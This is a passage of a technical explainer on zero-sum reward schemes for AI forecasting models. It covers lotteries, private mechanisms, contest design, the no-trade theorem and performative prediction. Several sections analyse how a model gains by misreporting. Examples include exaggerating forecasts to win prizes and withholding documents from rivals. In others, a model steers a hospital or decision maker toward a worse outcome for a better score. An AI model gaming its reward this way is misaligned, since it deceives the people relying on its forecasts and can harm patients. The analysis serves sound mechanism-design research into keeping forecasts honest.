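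Freeman and Pennock prove that every profitable lie has this form. The false forecast must exactly equal the new price and be on the other side of the old price from the model's belief. If the belief equals the old price, as here, the forecast must move away from it. A small error in predicting the rivals can therefore leave the liar with a bet that is unfavorable given its own belief. They also prove that, under a mild condition on the forecasts, this scheme is the only zero-sum one that bets fully, has a participation guarantee, and is anonymous, sybilproof and envy-free. Envy-free means that no model would expect a higher reward from another model's bets, at the price the other model paid, if it could afford them.

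With many participants, no single forecast moves the price much, so forecasters can rarely gain by lying. In simulations on the football data with very unequal stakes, Freeman and Pennock checked 82,150 forecasters and found a profitable lie for only 55, whose stakes averaged 119 times the mean. With equal stakes, they found none. But in groups of ten, about 10% of forecasters could gain by lying, and groups of AI models are often that small.

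In a large crowd, a model can't profit by lying, but reporting its exact belief earns it little more than an inexact report would. If the price is fixed at 0.5, a model that thinks an event is 80% likely gets the same bet whether it reports 0.8 or 0.6. This scheme therefore gives models a weaker incentive to report accurately than the weighted-score mechanism does, which matters if the organizer wants the individual forecasts and not just the price.

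### Escaping by lottery

The impossibility theorem covers schemes without random payments. Chen and colleagues avoid it by using a lottery. The organizer first calculates each model's stake plus its net reward under the weighted-score mechanism. Each model then gets lottery tickets in proportion to that amount, and one winner takes the whole pot. Each model's average reward stays the same, so the lottery is strictly truthful and keeps the participation guarantee. The rewards add up to zero in every draw.

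In the worked example, if the event happens, the models would hold 2.33, 0.955 and 0.715, so they win the pot of 4 with probabilities of about 58%, 24% and 18%. Any of the models might lose its whole stake, so none can promise any part of it to a side bet. Chen and colleagues use this worst draw to define full betting for random schemes.

This achieves less than the name suggests. The models' expected gains are the same as under the weighted-score mechanism, whereas the parimutuel consensus mechanism raised the first model's to 1.2. The lottery uses up the spare stakes by betting them on a random draw whose odds all the models agree on. The models at 0.8 and 0.3 could still make a side bet that depends on the draw. The first would hand the pot to the third if it wins the draw and the event does not happen, and the third would hand the pot to the first if it wins and the event does happen.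 By their own forecasts, this bet is worth about 0.27 to the first and 0.86 to the third.

But the lottery greatly increases the variance of rewards. If the event happens, the first model's average reward is 0.33, but the standard deviation is about 2. Every model except one loses everything, even if it forecasts well. Chen and colleagues suggest running the lottery only some of the time and the ordinary mechanism the rest, which still meets their definition.

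Their second scheme has less variable payoffs. The organizer divides the models into random pairs and, for each model, flips the recorded outcome with a known probability. It then corrects the score so that its average over the flips equals the score on the true outcome. This correction makes the scores vary more, and the organizer chooses the flipping probability so that at least one model in the pair could lose its whole stake. For two models at 0.8 and 0.3 with stakes of 1, this probability is about 37%. If the event happens, the model at 0.8 gains 0.225 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68, compared with 0.97 for a lottery between the same two models. In Chen and colleagues' simulations, the scheme also had a much lower variance than the lottery and left many more forecasters with a profit.

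Idle stakes are a problem mainly when the stakes are money. In training, the extra randomness would only make it harder for a model to learn which forecasts earn more.

### Keeping forecasts private

Rewards can reveal forecasts that the organizer has kept secret. Suppose the event happens in the worked example, and the models that forecast 0.5 and 0.3 compare their losses of 0.045 and 0.285. The rewards sum to zero, so the other model must have gained 0.33. Only a Brier score of 0.96 gives that gain, so that model must have forecast 0.8.

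Cummings, Pennock and Vaughan (2016), in *The Possibilities and Limitations of Private Prediction Markets*, consider employees who might not want colleagues to learn that they bet against their own team's project. They use a form of differential privacy, a standard way to measure how much a random output reveals about one input. A scheme has privacy level ε if changing one model's forecast never changes the probability of any set of rewards for its rivals by more than a factor of eᵋ. The guarantee holds even if all the rivals pool what they know. A smaller ε means more privacy, and for ε = 1 the factor is about 2.7.

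They show that privacy conflicts with an exact zero sum. A model's reward is always minus the sum of its rivals' rewards, so rivals who pool their results can calculate it exactly. The model's reward can therefore reveal no more about its forecast than the rivals are allowed to learn. With strong privacy, that reward has to be almost entirely noise.

They therefore keep the incentive and give up the exact zero sum. Their mechanism uses each model's own score without noise, multiplied by α = 1 − e⁻ᵋ. But in the average that the models have to beat, the organizer replaces each score s with a random number whose mean is αs. The number is 1 with probability (αs + β)/(1 + β) and −β otherwise, where β = e⁻ᵋ. Everyone's expected reward is then α times what the weighted-score mechanism would pay. The scheme is strictly truthful, anonymous, normal and sybilproof on average, and no model can lose more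 than its stake. The rewards add up to zero only on average over the random numbers.

The more obvious method of adding noise directly to the rewards fails because the noise would have to be unlimited to give this kind of privacy, so a model could lose more than its stake. If losses were capped to prevent this, the rewards would no longer be truthful.

At ε = 1, α is 0.63, so the incentives are 63% of their usual size. With 100 models and equal stakes, Cummings and colleagues' bound implies that every reward is within 0.19 stakes of its expected value at least 95% of the time. But the noise is the same for every model in proportion to its stake, so it doesn't cancel when the rewards are added up, and their total can have a standard deviation of almost 7 stakes. An organizer with a fixed pot cannot accept that, although one who runs many contests may.

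The conflict is not absolute, because an exact zero sum can coexist with moderate privacy if the models tolerate a lot of noise. The following construction combines the idea of a lottery with Cummings and colleagues' α and appears in neither paper. Two models each stake 1, and one draw decides who takes both stakes. Model 1 wins with probability

½ + (α/2)[s(p₁, x) − s(p₂, x)].

A model's expected reward is α times the difference between its score and its rival's, so honesty is strictly best, and the rewards sum to zero in every draw. Each model learns only whether it won. Changing the rival's forecast can change the probability of either result by a factor of at most 1/(1 − α), which equals eᵋ. An organizer with any even number of models can pair them at random and run this scheme on each pair. But each reward is +1 or −1 however many models take part, whereas Cummings and colleagues' noise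 shrinks as the number of models grows.

These schemes hide forecasts but not stakes. If models choose their stakes, as in Luo and colleagues' scheme, a model's stake reveals how far it expects to beat its rivals. Cummings and colleagues estimate that the simplest way to hide stakes as well would reduce α to (L/U)(1 − e^(−ε/n)) for n models with stakes between L and U. For ten models with stakes between 1 and 10 and ε = 1, α would be less than 0.01.

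### A single prize

Many contests give a single prize to the entrant with the best score. If each entrant pays an equal share of the prize, the rewards sum to zero, but honesty is no longer optimal. Suppose a model believes an event has a 70% chance and its only rival reports 75%. If the model reports 70%, it wins only if the event does not happen, so by its own belief it has a 30% chance of winning. If it reports 80%, it wins whenever the event happens, which raises that chance to 70%.

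People do exploit this. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) quotes Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 basketball-forecasting contest on Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions. He modelled both the games and the other competitors' likely submissions, then searched for the entry most likely to win a prize.

No rule for picking the winner can fix this without randomness. With the rivals' forecasts fixed, two reports that win in the same set of outcomes are equally good. A finite number of yes-or-no events has only finitely many such sets, but there are infinitely many possible reports. Many different reports must therefore win in exactly the same outcomes, so none of them can be strictly better than the others. Witkowski and colleagues use this argument to prove that no deterministic contest is strictly truthful.

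Their solution, which they call ELF (for Event Lotteries Forecasting), is to draw the winner at random. With n models and a score between 0 and 1, model i wins with probability

1/n + (1/n)[s(pᵢ, x) − the average of its rivals' scores].

The bracket is Kilgour and Gerchak's zero-sum reward, so these probabilities sum to 1, and they are never negative. In effect, each model stakes its equal 1/n chance of winning and ends up with a chance between 0 and 2/n. Honesty is strictly best even if the models aren't risk-neutral, because with only one prize, any model that prefers winning to losing does best by maximizing its chance of winning.

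In the example where the model believes 70% and its rival reports 75%, the model's chance of winning is now 50.1% if it reports honestly and 49.6% if it reports 80%. The lottery restores the incentive to report honestly but makes the contest close to a coin toss. Witkowski and colleagues prove that, for two forecasters and one event, a smooth, anonymous and strictly truthful contest that always favours the more accurate forecaster cannot favour that forecaster more than ELF does.

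### How many events it takes to find the best forecaster

With many events, the organizer can run a separate lottery for each one and give the prize to the model that wins the most lotteries. Honesty remains strictly best if the models regard the events as independent, meaning that news about one event would not change a model's forecast for another or what it expects of its rivals there. There is a small technical exception when a score can reach both 0 and 1. As the number of events grows, the most accurate model's chance of winning approaches 1.

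The approach needs many questions to identify the best forecaster, because even a perfect one wins each lottery with probability at most 2/n. If one bot in a contest the size of Metaculus' spring 2026 tournament, with 173 bots and 297 questions, were always certain and right while all the others were always certain and wrong, it would win 3.4 lotteries on average and each of the others 1.7. But the luckiest of the other 172 would usually win about six, so the perfect bot would take the prize only about one time in ten.

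Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters*, worked out how many events the lotteries need. They measure a forecaster's inaccuracy by the average squared distance between its beliefs and the events' true probabilities. Suppose an organizer has 100 forecasters and wants a 95% chance of choosing one whose inaccuracy is within 0.1 of the best forecaster's. Witkowski and colleagues' analysis shows that about 17.6 million events are enough, and Frongillo and colleagues' tighter analysis reduces this to about 444,000. If all the forecasters were honest, the organizer could choose the one with the best score and would need at most 1,520 events.

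The lotteries generally need on the order of n log n events, while choosing the best of n honest forecasters needs only on the order of log n. Frongillo and colleagues show that the n log n rate is unavoidable for a wider class of truthful contests that award one point per event and give the prize to whoever has the most points.

They close the gap by relaxing truthfulness slightly. Their contests choose a winner at random using Follow the Regularized Leader, a family of learning algorithms that favours high total scores more strongly as evidence builds up. In one well-known algorithm of this family, a model with total score S wins with probability proportional to e^(ηS), where η is a small positive number.

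A small η limits the incentive to lie because the result of one event then has little effect on anyone's chance of winning. With the Brier score, one event's outcome can change the odds that a given model wins by a factor of at most e^(2η), so the log-odds of the model's best report differ from its honest log-odds by at most 2η. With η = 0.05, a model that believes 70% would report between 68% and 72%. After many events, the models' total scores still differ by enough to identify the best ones.

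Frongillo and colleagues' definition of approximate truthfulness is stricter than the usual one, which only requires that a forecaster gain little by lying. In their contests, if a model's report is further than a set distance from its belief, another report would give it a better chance of winning whatever its rivals do. So if the models avoid such inferior reports, the organizer knows that their forecasts are nearly honest. The number of events needed grows only like log n, the best possible rate even for honest forecasters. The results assume independent events and fixed beliefs.

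### A tournament prize formula

Metaculus shares the pool in proportion to squared positive totals, which spreads the money over many bots. With only two bots, however, the totals are equal and opposite, so the bot with the positive total takes everything. The formula then has the same flaw as a single prize, and the model that believes 70% should again report 80% on a single question.

With many bots and questions, the incentive to exaggerate is smaller. Suppose a bot expects to have a total of A from the other questions, and the current question adds δ. Its prize is roughly proportional to

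(A + δ)² = A² + 2Aδ + δ².

The middle term rewards honesty, because δ is a logarithmic score minus something the bot can't influence. The last term rewards a large δ, whether positive or negative. Let L be the gap between the bot's log-odds and its rivals' average log-odds. When A is large, the bot balances the two terms by exaggerating this gap by about L/A. If its total is 10 in natural-log units, or about 0.034 per question over 297 questions, it should exaggerate the gap by about a tenth.

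Metaculus' description of the formula as "essentially proper" with enough independent questions is therefore fair for bots with a comfortable lead, but less so for average bots. For a bot whose expected total is zero, the cut-off at zero removes the penalty for a bad result. By the same calculation, such a bot would do best to exaggerate by about a quarter if its total has a standard deviation of 5. These estimates assume that the bot's report has little effect on the sum of everyone's squared totals, which is reasonable in a large field.

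A truthful alternative exists, but few contestants would find its prizes exciting. The organizer could average each bot's ELF probabilities over the questions and pay it that share of the pool. If 173 bots shared $50,000, the average prize would be $289 and none could exceed $578. The organizer would also need a bounded score. Witkowski and colleagues prove that no smooth, anonymous and strictly truthful contest can always favour the forecaster with the better expected logarithmic score, because that score has no lower limit. Metaculus' limits on extreme forecasts avoid this problem, but dividing the scores by the resulting range of almost 7 would make most differences between bots very small.

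### Which schemes have which properties

The table assumes fixed beliefs. For the contests, it treats the prize as a pot to which every model contributes equally.

| Scheme | Rewards add up to | Truthful | Participation guarantee | Full betting | Hides forecasts from colluding rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted-score mechanism | Exactly zero | Strictly | Yes | No | No |
| No-arbitrage mechanism | Zero or less | Strictly | Yes | No | No |
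| Double clinching auction | Zero or less | Weakly | Yes | Nearly, in large groups | No |
| Parimutuel consensus mechanism | Exactly zero | Nearly, in large groups | Yes | Yes | No |
| Weighted-score lottery | Exactly zero | Strictly | Yes | Only by the worst draw | No |
| Cummings and colleagues' private mechanism | Zero on average | Strictly | Yes | No | Yes |
| Paired private lottery | Exactly zero | Strictly | Yes | Only by the worst draw | Yes, with very noisy rewards |
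| Best scorer takes all, one event | Exactly zero | No | No | Yes | No |
| ELF, one event | Exactly zero | Strictly | Yes | Only by the worst draw | No |

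## When rivals hold information of their own

The participation guarantee assumes fixed beliefs, meaning that a model would keep its forecast even after learning what its rivals reported. The claim that honesty is a dominant strategy under the weighted-score mechanism when models choose their own stakes relies on the same assumption. How reasonable the assumption is depends on why the models disagree.

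### Different training and different documents

Luo and colleagues distinguish two extreme cases. In one, models with different training answer the same question from the same input. In the other, copies of a single model answer the same question after reading different documents.

It makes little sense to treat the copies' beliefs as fixed. If one copy reports 90%, another would have reported 90% too after reading the first copy's documents. The report is therefore evidence, and a copy that learns of it should revise its own forecast. Economists describe this situation with a common prior, meaning that everyone starts from the same probabilities and disagrees only because they have since observed different things.

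The assumption of fixed beliefs is more reasonable for differently trained models that read the same page, because a rival has no new facts to offer, although it may have reasoned better. In *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (Schneider and Schramm, 2025), GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro forecast 202 questions from Metaculus, read one another's forecasts and reasoning, and forecast again. When all three had the same background information, the logarithmic loss of their median forecast fell from 0.501 to 0.481. Groups of three copies of one model did not improve. Only one of the four setups gave a statistically significant improvement (p = 0.017), and this p-value was not corrected for testing four setups. The result is therefore modest evidence that the assumption is too strong even for models with the same input. We can learn little from the experiment about copies with different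 documents, because the extra information didn't improve the forecasts.

Li, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts*, tested that case with three copies of GPT-5.4-mini and 250 questions from the betting site Polymarket. All three copies received the same half of the documents on each question, and each remaining document went to only one copy. The copies then exchanged arguments and the documents they cited, but not their probabilities. Their average forecast had a mean squared error of 0.165, against 0.182 for copies that had all read every document and also saw one another's probabilities. But when copies that had read every document couldn't see one another's probabilities, their error was also 0.165, so the private documents may have mattered little on these questions. On 231 other questions, private documents did help, reducing the error from 0.243 to 0.221.

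These copies were not competing. Under a zero-sum reward that satisfies normality, a copy that shares a useful document improves its rivals' forecasts and lowers its own expected reward, so it has a reason to withhold the document or even mislead the others.

### When a rival's stake is evidence

A model reports before it sees the other forecasts, so the fact that they would change its belief is not alone a reason to misreport. Its rivals' stakes can give it a reason, because the weighted-score mechanism multiplies the model's own score by the rivals' share of the total stake. If rivals tend to stake more when the event is going to happen, the model's score counts for more in that case, so the model should report a higher probability than it believes.

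Suppose a model believes that an event has a 50% chance and stakes 1. Its only rival knows more, and will stake 3 if the event is going to happen and 1 if it is not. The rival's share of the total is then 3/4 if the event happens and 1/2 if it does not. Under the Brier score, the part of the model's expected reward that depends on its report p is

0.5 × 0.75 × [1 − (1 − p)²] + 0.5 × 0.5 × [1 − p²].

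This is highest at p = 0.375/(0.375 + 0.25) = 0.6. An honest report of 0.5 earns 0.00625 less on average.

For the general formula, let q be the model's belief. Let h₁ be the average share of the total stake that it expects its rivals to hold if the event happens, and h₀ the average share if it does not. The model maximizes

qh₁s(p, 1) + (1 − q)h₀s(p, 0).

Apart from a constant factor, this is the expected score of a forecaster with a different belief, so under any strictly proper score the best report is that belief:

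p = qh₁/[qh₁ + (1 − q)h₀].

The model should multiply its honest odds by h₁/h₀, which is 1.5 in the example. In the 2015 paper, Lambert and colleagues derive an equivalent formula in which the bias depends on how the model's share of the stakes correlates with the outcome.

The bias shrinks in a large group because rivals then hold nearly all the stakes in either case. If a model's own share never exceeds 5%, h₁ and h₀ both lie between 0.95 and 1, and the model should change its odds by a factor of at most 1.053. In the example, the model's best report falls from 0.6 with one rival to 0.536 with four that all stake 3 or 1 in the same way, 0.516 with ten, and 0.502 with a hundred. The bias depends on the model's share of the stakes, not the number of rivals, so a model that stakes 100 against the single rival should report about 0.75.

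A rival's stake carries information about the outcome when one outcome is easier to prove than the other. A leaked contract can prove that a merger is coming, for example, but nothing comparable can prove that it is not. A rival that knows the outcome either way would normally stake the maximum in both cases, so its stake would not indicate which outcome to expect. Lambert and colleagues give an example of lopsided evidence with stakes between 1 and 10. One player is always certain of the outcome and stakes 10. A second sometimes receives proof that the event will not happen, and stakes 10 if so and nothing otherwise. A third knows nothing and takes part for fun, with a stake of 1. This third player believes 50% but does best to report 42/85, or about 49.4%, because its rivals' total stake is sometimes higher when the event does not happen. Lambert and colleagues also show that if each player's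 evidence is equally reliable whichever way it points, there is an equilibrium in which everyone forecasts honestly, even if some players are much better informed than others.

Fixed stakes remove the bias, because h₁ and h₀ are then equal. A leave-one-out baseline like Luo and colleagues' also removes it, because only the model's own stake then multiplies its score. Lambert and colleagues attribute the bias to the zero sum and consider it intrinsic to all non-trivial wagering mechanisms. The earlier circle of three models avoids the bias and its rewards still sum to zero, but only because a model there can lose more than its stake, which Lambert and colleagues' definition rules out. The symmetric version of that construction brings the bias back, because a model's score also affects its reward through its rivals' baselines, in proportion to the rivals' stakes. In the two-model example, the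 best report would then be 0.667.

### The no-trade theorem

The model in the example has a bigger problem than the tilt. Its rival forecasts perfectly, so the model expects to lose 0.15 even with its best report, and it would do better to stay out. Under fixed beliefs it would have expected a gain. Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, prove a general result about when private information can lead people to trade or bet with each other. Their theorem has four premises:

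- No trader likes risk for its own sake. Risk-neutral traders qualify.
- Before the private information arrives, no trade that would benefit everyone remains to be made.
- The traders agree on how to interpret evidence. Given the facts that affect their payoffs, they all assign the same probability to each piece of evidence, though they may disagree about how likely those facts are.
- When they trade, it is common knowledge that the trade is feasible and that every trader finds it at least as good as not trading. Common knowledge means that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

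If all four hold, every trader must be indifferent between trading and not trading. If all the traders are strictly risk-averse, no trade takes place.

For risk-neutral models that have not yet placed any bets, the second and third premises together amount to a common prior, because models with different priors could make a bet that each expects to profit from. Suppose it is common knowledge that every model expects at least to break even. Then each model's average expectation, taken over all the private evidence it might have seen given what is common knowledge, cannot be negative. These averages all use the same prior and the rewards sum to zero, so the averages must also sum to zero. Each average is therefore zero, and no model can have seen evidence that gives it an expected gain.

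Milgrom and Stokey show how the reasoning works in a one-dollar bet at even odds, with five possible states of the evidence:

| State of the evidence | Probability of the state | Chance of the event in that state |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 80% |
| 2 | 20% | 25% |
| 3 | 10% | 50% |
| 4 | 20% | 75% |
| 5 | 25% | 20% |

The first trader would bet on the event, and can tell only whether the state is in {1, 2}, {3, 4} or {5}. The second would bet against it, and can tell only whether the state is in {1}, {2, 3} or {4, 5}. Suppose the state is 3. The first trader gives the event a two-thirds chance and the second gives it one third, so each thinks it has a two-thirds chance of winning, and they bet if neither thinks any further.

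But the second trader would refuse in state 1, where the event is 80% likely. So if the first trader knows that the state is 1 or 2, and the second accepts, the state must be 2. The event has only a 25% chance there, so the first trader should refuse. Likewise, the first trader would refuse in state 5, so the second should refuse on learning that the state is 4 or 5. Both could accept only in state 3, where the event has a 50% chance and the bet is worth nothing to either of them.

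If the same two traders kept their beliefs fixed, staked 1 each, and reported two thirds and one third, each would expect to gain 0.056 from the weighted-score mechanism. This gain is an example of the participation guarantee, which relies on each trader ignoring what the other's forecast reveals.

Lambert and colleagues (2008) acknowledge that their guarantee assumes at least one of the theorem's conditions fails. They argue that people do trade in zero-sum and even negative-sum markets, because they have different priors, are overconfident or don't reason as the theorem requires. Morris (2009) gives an example of overconfidence in *Trade and Information*. Alice receives a hint about which of two equally likely outcomes will occur. She thinks such hints are right 75% of the time, while Bob thinks 67%. Bob will pay her $24 if she predicts correctly, and she will pay him $60 if she doesn't.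 Alice expects to gain $3 and Bob expects to gain $4. (Morris's slides mistakenly give Bob's gain as $2.) They know all about each other's reasoning and still want to bet, because they disagree about how reliable the hint is.

Differently trained models can disagree in the same way about how much to trust a document, but copies of one model generally can't, so the theorem applies most naturally to copies. If copies could choose their stakes under the weighted-score mechanism and reasoned this way, the less informed ones would stake nothing, and the better informed ones would have no one to win from. Luo and colleagues' scheme can still reward an informed copy in that situation, but only because the organizer is willing to run a deficit.

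The theorem also concerns voluntary trade, but a developer can make every model take part in a training contest with a fixed stake. The less informed models then expect to lose, but honesty is still their best strategy because a false report would increase their expected loss.

### What identical copies earn

If all the models report the same forecast, every score equals the average, so every reward is zero whatever the stakes and the outcome. Identical copies with identical inputs therefore get zero reward unless their answers vary randomly, in which case their rewards average out to zero.

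This includes cases where they are all badly wrong. If three copies give an event a 95% chance and it does not happen, each has a Brier score of only 0.0975, but none loses anything. A copy still has an incentive to correct the mistake on its own. With equal stakes of 1, a copy that had reported 50% would have gained 0.435 from the other two.

In Li and colleagues' experiments, a single round of discussion reduced the differences between copies that had read the same documents by about three-quarters. Under fixed beliefs, a model's expected reward is proportional to the square of its distance from its rivals, so a contest held after the discussion would offer about a sixteenth of the expected reward of one held before it.

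### Who pays for research

A model may be able to improve its forecast by searching for documents or reasoning for longer, but this uses compute. Suppose two models each stake 1 on an event that both consider 50% likely, and either can find out the outcome in advance by using compute worth 0.1. If only one does so, it gains 0.125 from the other. If both do, their rewards are zero. Finding out therefore raises a model's reward by 0.125 whatever its rival does, so both find out, and both end up 0.1 worse off than if neither had.

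The waste grows with the number of models. With n models and equal stakes of 1, learning the outcome is worth 0.25(1 − 1/n) to each, however many rivals already know it. Each of ten models would therefore give up as much as 0.225 in reward to learn it. If learning it takes 0.2 from each, they give up 2 in total for information that a single model could have supplied, and the zero-sum rewards return none of it. Hirshleifer (1971) described the general problem that people have a private motive to acquire superior information even when it has no social usefulness, because it lets them gain at others' expense.

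Multiplying all the rewards would strengthen the incentive, but the group still couldn't recover its costs. In training this doesn't matter much, because the developer pays for the compute anyway and needs the rewards only to encourage useful research. Independent companies would need payment from outside the group. *Spot Check Equivalence* (2024) makes the same point about tournaments between workers, where the total payoff has to cover everyone's cost of effort or rational workers would leave. Financial markets have a similar problem. In the model of *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980), prices can only partly reflect what informed traders know, because otherwise those traders would get no return on what they spent to learn it.

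Lambert and colleagues leave a full model of costly information outside the scope of their 2015 paper, but they suggest adding a lump sum to the pot and dividing the larger pot by the same shares. In the two-model example, a lump sum of 0.2 is just enough to cover the cost if both models do the research, while a model that skipped it would lose 0.0375. If the sum were above about 0.286, that model would make a profit too, so the organizer has a fairly narrow range in which to pay for research without also attracting entrants that do none.

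The choice of score also affects the incentive to do research. With fixed stakes, the value of research to a model is its value to a lone forecaster under the same score, multiplied by the usual factor mᵢ(1 − mᵢ/M). Under the Brier score, this value is the factor times the variance of the forecasts that the research might lead to. Results about single forecasters therefore apply here too. *Optimal Scoring Rule Design under Partial Knowledge* (2021) studies which proper score gives the strongest incentive to gather information when payments are bounded, and finds that the Brier and logarithmic scores are each best in different settings. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) studies the same question for forecasters who dislike risk.

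Even when outside money funds the rewards, competition for them can waste the full amount. *Timely Information from Prediction Markets* (Schoenebeck, Yu and Yu, 2020) studies markets that reward only the first trader to bring in a piece of information. In one model, a trader's chance of learning the outcome rises in proportion to what it spends. Suppose there are three traders, spending 1/3 guarantees that a trader learns the outcome, and the prize and the information are each worth 1. Each trader spends the full 1/3, so their combined spending equals the information's full value. The best shared level of spending would be about 0.14 each, leaving an expected surplus of 0.38. For forecasts with a single deadline, Schoenebeck and colleagues propose an alternative that gives every honest trader the same expected reward, so nobody gains from being first. They prove that it leads traders to spend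 the amount that is best for the whole group, including the organizer.

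## Forecasts that influence what happens

The results so far assume that forecasting an event doesn't change it. But a published forecast of a bank run can make people withdraw their money. Researchers call this performative prediction. A strictly proper score can then reward a model for making the event more predictable, even if its forecast becomes less accurate.

Suppose a bank run has a 42% chance if the published forecast is 0%, and each extra percentage point in the forecast adds 0.3 points to that chance. A forecast of 60% is then accurate and has an expected Brier score of 0.760, where higher is better. A forecast of 67.5% raises the true chance to only 62.25%, but its expected score is 0.762. The model's score improves because moving the chance of a run further from 50% adds more to the score than the roughly five-point error takes away.

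In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) call a forecast a fixed point if it is still accurate after people have reacted to it. They show that the forecast with the highest expected score is generally not a fixed point. If a forecast of a yes-or-no event has only limited influence, an organizer can design a scoring rule that makes the forecast with the highest expected score as close to a fixed point as desired. They prove that this is impossible with more than two outcomes.

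Sometimes no accurate forecast exists. Hudson describes an intensive-care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted chance of dying is above 70%. For one type of patient, the chance is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. Any forecast above 70% is too high because the patient then gets extra care, and any other forecast is too low because the patient doesn't. Under the Brier score, the model does best by reporting exactly 70%, which has an expected score of 0.87, compared with less than 0.59 for any forecast that triggers the care. The model therefore maximizes its score by giving a forecast that leaves these patients without the care they need.

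### Asking about each action separately

The hospital could instead ask for two forecasts, one for each treatment. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) shows that this helps if the forecast influences the outcome only through the choice of treatment, because the chance of death under each treatment then does not depend on the forecast. The correct answers are 90% without extra care and 20% with it.

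The hospital can check only one of the two answers, though. If the model reports both honestly, the patient gets extra care and the expected Brier score is 0.84. If the model reports 90% without extra care but falsely reports 95% with it, the patient gets no extra care, so the hospital never tests the false forecast and the expected score is 0.91.

Othman and Sandholm identified this problem in *Decision Rules and Decision Markets* (2010). In their example, a decision maker has two possible actions. Action 1 leads to a good outcome with probability 0.5 and action 2 with probability 0.25. The decision maker takes whichever action has the better forecast, and the model receives the logarithmic score of its forecast for that action. If the model is honest, the decision maker takes action 1 and the expected score is ln 0.5 = −0.69. If the model reports 20% for action 1 and 25% for action 2, the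 decision maker takes action 2, and the expected score rises to

0.25 ln 0.25 + 0.75 ln 0.75 = −0.56.

The model has halved the chance of a good outcome, and the only forecast anyone can check is accurate. The Brier score creates the same incentive, since the model scores 0.75 for honesty and 0.81 for understating the chance of a good outcome from action 1.

They prove that no symmetric score can fix this for a single forecaster if the decision maker always takes the action that looks best. A symmetric score treats all outcomes alike, regardless of which one the decision maker wants. With such a score, an honest forecast of a yes-or-no event has its lowest expected score at 50%, so a model prefers a 25% chance of success to a 50% chance.

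Boeken and colleagues prove a broader impossibility result for cases where the organizer doesn't know how the forecasts affect the choice. A contrary decision maker might take the less predictable action whenever the forecasts are nearly correct. In that case, a model can gain by misreporting its forecast even for the action that the decision maker takes.

### Competing forecasters

Hudson's solution is to ask two or more models to forecast the outcome of every action. After the decision maker takes an action, each model receives Kilgour and Gerchak's reward for its forecast for that action, which is its own score minus the average score of its rivals.

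Let q(a) be the true chance of a good outcome under action a, and let pᵢ(a) be model i's forecast. Under the Brier score, model i's expected reward is

[the average of (pⱼ(a) − q(a))² over its rivals] − (pᵢ(a) − q(a))².

As before, the difficulty term cancels. If all the models are honest, each model's expected reward is zero under every action, so the reward gives it no incentive to favor any action.

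The decision maker also needs a rule for combining conflicting forecasts. Under Hudson's main rule, which is optimistic, the decision maker judges each action by the most favorable forecast any model gives for it, then takes the action that looks best.

In Othman and Sandholm's example, suppose one of two models reports 20% for action 1 while the other reports the true 50%. The decision maker still takes action 1, and the first model's expected loss is 0.09. If both models report 20%, the decision maker takes action 2 and each model's expected reward is zero, but either could gain 0.09 by reporting 50% for action 1. A model could also get action 2 chosen by reporting 60% for it, but it would lose about 0.12 to an honest rival.

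By Hudson's theorem, if there are at least two models and they all know the true chances, honesty is an equilibrium and the decision maker takes the best action in every equilibrium. Honesty is strictly best when forecasting the action the decision maker takes, but only weakly best for the other actions, because their forecasts don't enter the reward. The proof has three steps, which are easiest to follow when the decision maker only wants the highest chance of a good outcome and no two actions tie.

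First, every model's expected reward is zero in equilibrium. The participation guarantee gives a model that is honest about every action an expected reward of at least zero, whatever the decision maker does. Every model's expected reward in equilibrium is therefore at least zero, and because the rewards add up to zero, none can be higher.

Next, no forecast in equilibrium makes any action look better than the best action really is. Suppose some forecast did. The decision maker would take the action with the most favorable forecast, and that forecast, from some model j, would be too favorable. Any other model could report the truth about that action without changing the decision, because the optimistic rule would still use j's forecast. The truthful model would then beat j and expect a positive reward, which contradicts the first step.

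Finally, no model understates how good the best action is. If one did, another could report the truth about it. By the second step, no other action looks better, so the decision maker would take the best action, and the honest model's expected reward would again be positive. The forecasts for the best action are therefore neither too high nor too low, and the decision maker takes it.

Optimism can be hard to stick to when models disagree, because it means ignoring the less favorable forecasts. Hudson considers three other rules.

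| Decision rule | How the decision maker chooses | Number of models | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | By the most favorable forecast for each action | Two or more | Ignores less favorable forecasts |
| Average | By the mean forecast for each action | Two | Can fail with more models |
| Random model | By the forecasts of one model drawn at random | Two or more | Ignores the other models |
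| Disagreement-seeking | Takes an action on which the models differ, if there is one | Two or more | Small errors lead to arbitrary actions |

The average rule can fail in larger groups because a single model may be unable to correct a shared error. Suppose six models all report 0% for action 1 and the true 25% for action 2. If one switches to 100% for action 1 and 0% for action 2, the averages are 17% and 21%, and the decision maker still takes action 2. No model can profit by deviating, so this bad outcome is an equilibrium. The disagreement-seeking rule makes honesty strictly best for every action, but only if the models' forecasts contain no errors.

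An action also has to be specific enough that a forecast can't influence how it is carried out. In Hudson's example, a diner asks for forecasts about nearby restaurants without saying which dish they would order, so a forecast can still influence the choice of dish. Listing every dish at every restaurant removes this influence but makes a long list. The decision maker can split the list in half, ask what would happen if the final choice came from each half, and repeat with the better half. This takes ten comparisons for 1,024 options, and it preserves the incentives because the models can predict the later choices.

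### Whether other scores would work

Hudson also proves a uniqueness theorem. In the published version, any symmetric scoring rule that achieves these incentives whatever the decision maker's preferences must give each model Kilgour and Gerchak's reward, calculated from a symmetric strictly proper score, plus a term h that may depend on the rivals' forecasts but not on the model's own. Hudson sets h to zero. If h were instead the same nonzero constant for every model, the incentives would not change, but the rewards would no longer sum to zero. The theorem therefore shows that the rule must compare each model with its rivals, but its rewards need not sum to exactly zero.

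Symmetry here also means treating all the models alike, so the theorem doesn't cover the weighted-score mechanism with unequal stakes or the ring of three models. These two mechanisms also cancel the difficulty term, because they base rewards on differences between scores.

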